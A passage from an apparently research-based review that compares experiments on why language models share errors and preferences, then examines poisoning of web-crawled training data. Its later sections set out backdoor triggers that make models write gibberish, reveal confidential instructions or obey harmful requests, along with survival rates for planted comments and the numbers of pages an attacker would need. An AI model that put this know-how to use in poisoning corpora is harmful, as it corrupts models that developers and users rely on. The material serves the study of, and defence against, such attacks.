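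They then measured how much exposure to a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of the benefit from exposure in the same copy. Complete transfer would give 100 per cent. The result was −2.6 per cent in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5 per cent in one with 7 billion, which amounts to no transfer. Training on exactly the same documents in both copies, apart from the invented facts, did not help either.

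Yet the token embeddings of the two copies had a similar structure, and a simple linear transformation could largely align them. The model had learned the same language twice but kept the facts from each copy separate. When Gaber and colleagues made each pair of matching tokens share half of their embedding, transfer between the copies rose to 82.7 per cent.

The experiment concerns two vocabularies in one model, so it does not measure how often separate models have similar representations but different facts.

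## Training experiments that separate web data from other causes

Gaber and colleagues could trace what their model learned back to its training text because they had chosen which facts to include. Researchers could similarly test the archive's effect by training otherwise identical models with and without Common Crawl and comparing their mistakes. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest experiments vary the random seed, corpus, architecture or post-training, but most measure accuracy or general behaviour instead of shared errors.

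### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers would need five corpora of equal size that cover the same years and subjects. Two filtering pipelines would each produce one corpus from Common Crawl, as rival developers' pipelines do now. Each pipeline would then produce a second corpus from its own crawl of the web, to imitate a world without a shared archive. The fifth would consist of books, papers and newspapers that no web crawler had gathered.

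The researchers would train several models of the same design on each corpus, changing only the seed, the number that sets a model's random starting weights and the order of its training text. Without these repeats, they might mistake the effect of a different seed for the effect of a different corpus.

Researchers would then count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Comparing accuracy would not be enough, because two models that each get 30 per cent of a test wrong could miss all the same questions or have no missed questions in common. The results below are invented to show how to read such a comparison.

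| What the two models learned from | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| The same corpus, with different seeds | 50% |
| Two filtered versions of Common Crawl | 46% |
| Two separate crawls of the web | 44% |
| A web crawl and the library | 36% |

In this example, sharing the archive accounts for 2 points of agreement (46 − 44), and learning from the web accounts for another 8 (44 − 36). The remaining 36 points come from everything else the models have in common, such as their architecture and the plausible-looking wrong answers in the test.

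To measure the other causes, the researchers would repeat the training with a second architecture and give every base model two kinds of post-training. With three seeds, that makes 30 base models (5 × 2 × 3) and 60 assistants. Some test questions would have to be about errors that appear on very few pages, because any two crawlers would collect an error as widely copied as the canal's wrong date. Small models memorise little rare text, so the experiment would need larger models, which are expensive to train.

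### The same text with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to measure the effect of the random seed alone. All 50 models were trained on the Pile. Their accuracy depended on model size and hardly at all on the seed, except in two runs where training had briefly become unstable.

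The individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which has the same formula as CAPA but calculates expected agreement, E, from how often each model picks each option, not from its accuracy. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of school science questions. If the models chose four options about equally often, E would be about 0.25, and two models with the same design and training text would disagree on about 37.5 per cent of the questions.

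Agreement was higher early in training, when κ reached about 0.7. Models at that stage probably rely mostly on how common each word is, and they diverge as they learn subtler patterns.

κ counts agreement on right answers as well as on errors, so it does not isolate shared errors. Still, the result shows that much of a small model's behaviour depends on chance even when the corpus is the same. If only one model is trained on each of two corpora, a difference between them could easily come from the seed.

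### Many corpora from one archive

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) varied the corpus while keeping the training method fixed. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. The largest models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens. There were 75 of these base models, more than twice as many as the ideal experiment would need.

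Developers usually choose a corpus for a large model by trying the candidates on small models first, and Magnusson and colleagues tested how well that works. They ranked the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters, and this ranking correctly predicted the better of two corpora for the largest models about 80 per cent of the time. The choice of corpus therefore has a repeatable effect on accuracy, although changing only the random seed could also shift a large model's accuracy, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora.

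*DataDecide* does not report whether the models got the same questions wrong. It also has no control group trained without Common Crawl, because all 25 corpora contain text from it. Some are well-known filtered versions of it, such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Others are mixtures, or versions of DCLM with a further quality filter applied.

The researchers released all the models, so others can compare their failures item by item. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this for failures of safety training. They found that two models' failure rates on the same prompts correlated at 0.984 if the models came from one pretraining run, 0.811 if they shared only a corpus, and 0.779 if they shared neither.

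Changing the seed therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowered it by only another 0.032. This is the closest existing work to the ideal experiment, but the small second drop could mean either that the corpus matters little to which prompts a model fails on, or that the 25 corpora had similar effects because they all came largely from Common Crawl. Only testing a corpus without Common Crawl could distinguish these explanations.

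The result may not apply to factual mistakes either. All the models had the same safety training, and some prompts are harder than others for any model, so a high correlation was likely whatever the corpus. A model can learn an obscure false date only if the date is in its corpus, so the choice of corpus should matter more for such errors.

### Three architectures

Nearly all the models people use are transformers, so a shared design could explain some of their similarity. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six transformers and six models each of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They used the same six seeds for each design, so models with the same seed learned from the same text in the same order.

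They then compared the probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences from FineWeb. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more between models, even when both the seed and the architecture differed.

The models also went through the same stages in the same order during training. Their predictions first followed how common each word was, then how often it came after the previous word, then after the previous two words, and so on. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in larger transformers, with up to 12 billion parameters, and in models trained on two different corpora, the Pile and OpenWebText. Word and phrase counts from the other corpus predicted a model's behaviour about as well as counts from its own. This fits the argument that common phrases are about equally frequent in any large sample of text.

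However, word probabilities measure general behaviour and, like internal representations, can be similar in models that give different answers to factual questions. The 0.93 figure also comes from models with fewer than 170 million parameters, all trained on OpenWebText. It therefore shows that architecture had little effect on these predictions, but not how changing the corpus would affect them.

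### Swapping the instruction data

Post-training could also add similarities between models or hide existing ones. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that had turned each into an assistant. They trained each base model separately on both datasets, with three seeds each, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent death rate.

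Models with the same base had more similar score profiles than models with the same instruction data, so the biases came mainly from the base model. Itzhak and colleagues found the same with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The result shows that some biases begin before post-training, when web text could cause them. But OLMo and T5 have different biases even though both were trained on C4, the same part of Common Crawl. The models also differ in architecture and in the rest of their training text, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several corpora but judged this too expensive.

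### Where favourite metaphors come from

Researchers have most closely studied the origin of the uniform answers that Jiang and colleagues called an artificial hivemind. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the ideas models produce most often come from pretraining, and that post-training mostly brings them out.

They first gave the 100 open-ended requests from that study to two sizes each of the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models after each stage of post-training. The stages are, in order, instruction training on sample answers, preference training on ranked answers, and training that rewards answers a program can check. The table shows the average similarity among 50 answers that one model gave to the same request.

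| Model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The OLMo models' answers were already very similar after the first stage, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The evidence for early similarity is weaker for Tulu, where preference training raised the similarity score by about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.70 between answers with different ideas, so if the two sets of scores are comparable, the smaller Tulu model's answers may still have been quite varied after the first stage.

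Models could have learned their most common metaphors from instruction data. To test this, Fortier and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five topics in the test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that models usually choose for them. The trained model still most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common image made up 39 per cent of the answers on a topic. Metaphors for hope varied more.

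They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already preferred, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. A deliberately odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, did not take hold.

In the test of metaphors for time, the researchers also added several copies of the odd metaphor, and the model learned it with five to seven copies. Seven copies are less than 1 per cent of the small training set. Post-training can therefore introduce a new favourite, contrary to the paper's broader claim that it only amplifies existing ones. But the model went through the data 14 times, so even the single copy, which was not enough for the model to learn the metaphor, had appeared 14 times.

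Base models showed similar preferences without any post-training. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the start of a sentence to complete. The completions varied widely until the researchers put a friendly, assistant-like opening line before it. Llama then compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

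These preferences depend partly on the prompt. When the researchers instead showed Llama three well-known metaphors as examples, it used the river metaphor 82 per cent of the time, but with less conventional examples the figure fell to 27 per cent.

Fortier and colleagues report that a metaphor's frequency in the pretraining corpus does not by itself predict whether models will favour it. If so, counting phrases in Common Crawl would not be enough to identify models' favourite metaphors. They call this analysis preliminary, give no figures, and state elsewhere that they did not analyse pretraining corpora directly. The experiments therefore trace at least some favourites to the base model, but do not show which text produced them.

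### How post-training can still make answers uniform

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes far more to post-training. Liu asked models 200 factual questions ten times each and grouped the answers by how many pairs of letters they had in common. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0 per cent of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5 per cent with the post-trained version. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the post-trained model replied every time that they pass harmlessly through the body.

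The figure varied widely between model families. It was 5.5 per cent for a post-trained Llama model and 1.0 per cent for a post-trained Mistral model, the same as for the Qwen base model. Liu attributes the variation partly to the developers' methods, but the three models also differ in size and pretraining.

The exact percentages are doubtful. Raising the Qwen model's output limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the figure from 32 to 8 per cent in a test with 50 questions, but the paper's summary gives 33.5 per cent for 200 questions at the 200-token limit. Liu also reports that the figure rises when answers must be more alike to count as one group, although a stricter rule can only lower it. The contrast between base and post-trained models is more reliable, because Liu tested both in the same way.

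Liu's result is compatible with a preference that begins in pretraining. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in half of its answers, and post-training raises this to 90 per cent. The chance that ten answers all use the river rises from 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰) to 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Post-training would have produced nearly all the uniformity, even though the river was already the most common comparison.

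The same change can make two models more alike or less alike. If both come to use the river more often, the chance that both use it rises from 25 to 81 per cent, but if one comes to use the river more often and the other a thief, they agree less often. Liu compared each model only with itself, so the results do not show which happens.

The two papers also measure different things. Liu tested a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters and found almost no uniformity (0.5 per cent), while Fortier and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.807 for nearly the same model. Answers, especially long ones, can share a topic and a general idea but be worded quite differently.

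The papers also disagree about which stage matters more. Liu found a larger effect from preference training in one family of models, where the figure was 0 per cent for the base model, 1.5 per cent after instruction training and 4.0 per cent after preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests there is no general answer. It compares two assistants, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety in instruction training, while Instruct lost it in preference training.

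Post-training seems to make models from different families less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well Qwen, Llama and OLMo models predicted nearly 26 million responses by participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, though the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-trained models. The post-trained models' less varied answers don't fully explain the difference, because their most likely answers also matched people's less often. This result doesn't show that post-training makes models more like one another, since each could become less like people in a different way.

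### Learning from another model's output

Two models can also resemble each other because one was trained on the other's output, or because both were trained on a third model's output. Training on another model's output is common in open development. For example, some of the Llama 2 and Mistral versions that Itzhak and colleagues tested had been trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

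The best documented case of the effect comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same ChatGPT conversations and found that the two models became hard to tell apart. The models' pretraining data had not changed, so the web archive could not have caused the new resemblance. In the experiment with Llama 2 and Mistral, however, the models' bias profiles still depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Training on another model's output may therefore transfer its wording more easily than its biases, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

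This cause is hard to rule out even in careful work. Fortier and colleagues used Claude to write the metaphors they added to the training data, including 30 meant to show only the format. Those 30 contained none of the tested images, but they could have passed on some of Claude's preferences in metaphors. Some base models preferred rivers and thieves without any such training, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

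A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on answers to the same set of requests. Some copies would be trained on ChatGPT's answers, some on another chatbot's, and some on answers written by people. If only the copies trained on ChatGPT's answers began to date the canal to 1832, as ChatGPT did, the error would have come from ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues ran part of this test, using answers from two chatbots and none from people, but they compared style instead of mistakes.

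The table sets each possible cause of similarity beside the experiment that comes closest to isolating it.

| Cause | Experiment | Finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | van der Wal and colleagues: one corpus, ten seeds | Stable accuracy, but only moderate agreement on answers (κ about 0.5) | Small models; right and wrong answers counted together |
| Choice of corpus | Magnusson and colleagues: 25 corpora, one training method | Corpora differ repeatably in accuracy | No comparison of errors; no corpus without Common Crawl |
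| Corpus against seed | Chang and colleagues: the same 25 corpora | A new seed changes which safety prompts a model fails on more than a new corpus does | No factual errors; no corpus without Common Crawl |
| Architecture | Michaelov and colleagues: three designs, same text | Word probabilities correlate at 0.93 or more | General behaviour of small models only |
| Base model against instruction data | Itzhak and colleagues: swapped instruction data | Biases follow the base model | Corpus and architecture change together |
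| Instruction training | Fortier and colleagues: added metaphors | Brings out existing favourites; adds a new one only after several copies | One base model and five topics; source text unknown |
| Post-training as a whole | Liu: base and post-trained versions | Uniform answers rise from 1.0% to 28.5% in one model | Compares each model only with itself |
| Another model's output | Sun and colleagues: two base models, same ChatGPT conversations | Style becomes hard to tell apart | No comparison of factual errors |
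| Shared archive | None found | Unknown | Needs matched corpora from separate crawls |

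## Experiments on planting content in web-crawled training data

Researchers who plant text in a corpus know exactly what they added, so they can check what became of it. Planted text is a danger only if it gets through crawling and filtering and then changes the behaviour of a model trained on it. Experiments show that both can happen. In the best-known result, 250 documents were enough to produce a narrow behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular string. This does not show that 250 documents can change what a model says about ordinary subjects.

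### Getting into a dataset

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether that was realistic. They began with image datasets published as lists of web addresses, from which developers download the images themselves. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the developer receives. Some of the domain names had lapsed and were for sale, and for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two large datasets.

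Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so it does not have this weakness. But if someone alters a page shortly before the crawler arrives, the snapshot keeps the altered version even if the site's owner restores the page the next day.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have entered 6.5 per cent of English articles in one of the dated copies Wikipedia publishes, ignoring obstacles such as blocks on suspicious editors. For other languages the median was 8.2 per cent. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two image collections for signs that anyone had bought web addresses to plant images, and found none.

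However, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, so altering 6.5 per cent of its articles would affect about 0.004 per cent of the corpus. An attacker would need to plant text on ordinary web pages to reach more of the corpus.

### From a reader's comment to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in readers' comments would survive the journey from web page to corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the results through the Dolma 3 pipeline. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still had them passed the filters. The chance that planted text reaches the corpus from a randomly chosen crawled page is therefore

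0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.)

The 5.5 per cent is the share of pages that passed all three filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4 per cent of the rest, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what remained. Removing duplicates did not change the figure.

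Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. A comment's survival seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Repeatedly revising the planted comments in response to the filters' decisions did not significantly improve their chances of passing.

The estimate is probably too high for a real attack, because a page that shows comments may not accept new ones. In a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23 per cent) let people post without an account. If the same share applied to the pages in the estimate, the result would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Some sites would also block or delete automated comments, but a stored copy of a page does not show which sites would do so.

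The crawler must also fetch the page again after somebody adds the comment. Graf and colleagues did not have to account for this because they started from pages that were already in a snapshot. The crawler does not return to every page, but a comment that stays up has more than one chance to enter the training data if a developer combines many snapshots.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages, while Dolma 3 is a filtered corpus. The 0.13 per cent figure also assumes that an attacker tries every page in the crawl.

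Advertisements also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Most slots were empty because advertisements appear only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages and ran their code, most advertisements appeared, but inside frames that kept their contents out of the page's text. None of the text that did reach the page came from an advertiser. A private crawler that runs pages' code would therefore probably miss advertisers' text too.

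### What planted text can do to a model

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of planted text outlast post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them planted, and then post-trained the models to act as assistants.

The experiments tested four effects. Three depended on a trigger, a string that activates the planted behaviour when it appears in a prompt. The trigger was meant to make the models write gibberish, repeat their confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth effect, a preference for a chosen product or a false factual claim, was meant to appear whenever the subject came up, without a trigger. After post-training, all the effects were still measurable except compliance with harmful requests.

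Planting 0.1 per cent of the corpus took 100 million tokens in this experiment, and would take 10 billion in a corpus of 10 trillion. The gibberish effect also persisted at 0.001 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the other effects below 0.1 per cent.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker did not need to plant a fixed share of the corpus to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, so larger corpora were not safer. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each corpus. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

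The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model further so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Again, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on, not on their share of the text.

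If 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant a comment succeed, an attacker would have to try roughly 186,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl to get 250 pages with planted comments into the corpus. At 0.03 per cent, the attacker would have to try about 820,000. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so even 250 surviving comments might not have the same effect.

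It is also unclear whether the effect of 250 documents would persist in a finished assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of whether planted text can make AI agents take harmful actions, cites both experiments as evidence that such effects survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues did find this, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether the effect survives realistic post-training.

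### Why 250 documents may not change a belief

If a trigger string appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, a model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted documents. When the planted claim is about a real subject, other pages usually also influence what the model learns.

Suppose that 400 pages date the canal to 1832 and somebody adds 250 that date it to 1790. The planted pages would be 38 per cent of those that give a date. That share would fall to about 0.25 per cent if the canal were famous and 100,000 pages already gave its date, and rise to 98 per cent if only five did. The number of planted pages needed to change a model's answer therefore probably depends on how many pages already cover the subject, which would make obscure subjects the easiest targets. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text on the web are vulnerable for the same reason.

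*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this reasoning. It finds that the more often a fact appears in an OLMo model's training text, the more likely the model is to recall it correctly.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on text consisting entirely of statements about 52 subjects. They varied the proportion of true and false statements.

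| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

Even when half the statements were false, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because they had already learned the right one. The paper's abstract wrongly implies that a 50 per cent share was enough to change more than 55 per cent of answers. The experiment shows that the balance between competing claims matters, but it is a poor guide to how much text an attacker would need, because a real corpus contains vast amounts of text on other subjects.

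The number of documents matters too, but with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Most of the false claims still had no effect at 500 documents per fact, even though the documents were not mixed into a web corpus.

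### Planted preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to see whether comments like those in their estimate would change a model's preferences. They wrote short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, for three pairs of companies, and mixed them into web text from Dolma 3. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers then gave each model new pairs of statements that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the chosen company.

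Without planted text, the models preferred the chosen company 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.001% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
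| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, it had an effect of about 20 points on base models of every size. Post-training removed most of this effect, especially in the larger models. About 40 per cent of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 per cent in the two largest.

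The remaining effects in the largest models are small enough that they could be noise. Each score is based on 20 test items per pair of companies, and in the 709-million-parameter model the smaller dose had the larger effect. In the most natural of the three formats tested, which doesn't label questions and answers, planted text raised the 1.3-billion-parameter base model's score by 18.2 points, but after post-training the effect was a decrease of 0.3 points.

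These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that preferences planted at the same rate of 0.1 per cent persisted in larger models. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added a stage of preference training. Neither experiment shows which difference matters. Both experiments used models far smaller than current assistants, so the downward trend with size may not continue.

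The table gives some support to the idea that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The base model with 709 million parameters was trained on roughly 280,000 planted tokens at the 0.001 per cent rate, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 at the 0.01 per cent rate, and its preference moved by 9.5 points. The effects were similar even though the share of planted text differed tenfold. Alternatively, larger models may learn more from each example.

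Even so, if each exchange is about 50 tokens long, 280,000 tokens is some 5,600 exchanges, far more than 250 comments. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 4 million pages to place that many. Post-training also reduced the resulting shift to 1.5 points.

### One planted text and several developers

The 0.13 per cent estimate applies only to Dolma 3's pipeline. Graf and colleagues did not run the same comments through a second pipeline or test them in pages from a separate crawl, and they caution that large companies' crawlers and filters may differ. DCLM's pipeline is much like Dolma 3's and would probably give a similar figure. FineWeb-Edu's differs more, so its figure is harder to predict. A multilingual corpus could be more exposed, because without the English filter the estimate would rise to about 0.33 per cent if the other rates stayed the same.

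A single comment is much more likely to reach two developers' corpora if their pipelines keep the same pages. Suppose both developers use the same snapshot and each pipeline has the pass rates that Graf and colleagues measured. If the pipelines keep exactly the same pages, a comment on a random page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching both corpora. If they select pages independently, the chance is about 0.005 per cent (0.034 × 0.0395²), or 25 times lower.

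The overlap matters much less to an attacker who plants text widely. Attempts on 200,000 pages would put an average of about 270 planted pages into each corpus, even if the corpora had hardly any of those pages in common. The average would be about the same if the developers crawled the web separately, provided their crawlers reached as many of the targeted pages.

Sharing Common Crawl makes the most difference for content that is online only briefly or on only a few pages. If a site deletes a planted comment after two days, separate crawlers must each visit within those two days to collect it. With a shared archive, one visit makes the comment available to every developer who uses that snapshot, including those who download it years later. As in the earlier example of three developers, a shared archive makes the content more likely to reach all developers, but also more likely to reach none.

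A text that enters several corpora may still affect only some of the resulting assistants, because developers post-train their models differently. Post-training removed one of Zhang and colleagues' four effects and most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

### Defences

Developers can protect lists of web addresses by recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the collections that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted this method. However, this check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying each copy while moderators correct it. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch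 from 50 to 90 per cent.

Neither method works well for Common Crawl. A hash can prove that a page has not changed since the crawl, but not that it was trustworthy when the crawler fetched it, and no moderators review the whole web. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could instead trust content only if it appears on many websites. That would force an attacker to plant content on more sites, but it would not stop a widely copied mistake such as the canal's wrong date. It would also remove true information that only one site has published.

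Graf and colleagues suggest measures aimed at comments but did not test them. Sites could require accounts or limit how often people post. Developers could remove comments during text extraction, treat pages with open comment forms more cautiously, or compare snapshots to find recently added text. Removing every comment would prevent attacks through comments, but it would also discard useful discussion, and attackers could still publish their own pages.

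Ordinary filters are more likely to catch gibberish than fluent claims. Zhang and colleagues argue that planted opinions in normal English lack the signs of poor quality that filters detect, and the survival rates reported by Graf and colleagues are consistent with this.

Rewriting pages with a language model, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron-CC, has a similar weakness. Graf and colleagues took pages containing planted text, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what remained of the planted text.

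| Planted content | Pages that still had it after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Trigger that accompanied the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by repeated instructions | 1.0% |

Rewriting would therefore probably remove most documents like those in the 250-document experiment but leave about two thirds of the planted opinions. The researchers tested only one rewriting model and one set of instructions. Rewriting also offers little protection if the developer trains on the original pages as well.

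Other researchers look for statistical traces that many planted examples share. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that such a filter suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept more clean data than some competing methods. But the tests used captioned images instead of web text, and the filter removed harmless examples from collections with nothing planted in them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies sets of prompts and answers, concludes that poisoning can survive defences that inspect the data.

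Further training on clean text may weaken planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues continued training the models that switched to German, the trigger slowly became less effective. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they tested too few mixtures to explain why.

Developers could find out how exposed their models are by planting harmless triggers in their training data at known rates, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and checking which ones still work in the finished assistant. If several companies planted the same harmless text in copies of one snapshot before filtering, they could also measure how often it gets through more than one company's pipeline.

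## Propaganda found in the archive and in model answers

Governments publish far more text on the web than researchers have ever planted in a corpus. Researchers have found Chinese state text in a filtered corpus and shown that such text can change a model's answers, although they can only infer its effect on commercial chatbots. Common Crawl also contains pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Chatbots have repeated the network's claims, but they probably found them by searching the web.

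### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The Chinese government scripts some newspaper articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 530,694 of these articles and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl.

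The researchers compared runs of five consecutive words and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two documents with 100 different runs each, for example, would need to share at least 20. A web page could therefore match by quoting part of a state article among other material.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was about the same for pages about football and the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for pages that mentioned various political leaders and institutions.

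Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber the documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site by about 41 to 1. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts state wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's wording only on Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the state text.

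### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised state text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first half of each phrase and compared the completion with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of characters they had to change, add or remove to turn the completion into the real ending was less than 40 per cent of the length.

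The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases, so they had probably trained on text containing state wording. This doesn't show that the text came from Common Crawl, since the same phrases appear all over the Chinese web.

### Training a model on state news

Only one part of the study controlled a model's training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. Each version was trained on one kind of document: scripted news, unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled media, or general web pages without state wording. Every version then had the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had not been trained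 on the Chinese documents.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to a question in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The original model and the version trained on general web pages both described China as autocratic, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles the model described it as a democracy.

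This is causal evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers. But all three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text in general. The scripted news had the largest effect, and the difference between its effect and those of the other two is the best measure of what the scripts added.

The share of scripted documents was also unrealistically high. A random sample of 6,400 Chinese documents from CulturaX would contain about 105 with state wording, whereas all 6,400 in the experiment were scripted. The model also saw them last before post-training, and models tend to retain recent text better. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have measured the size of the effect in commercial models.

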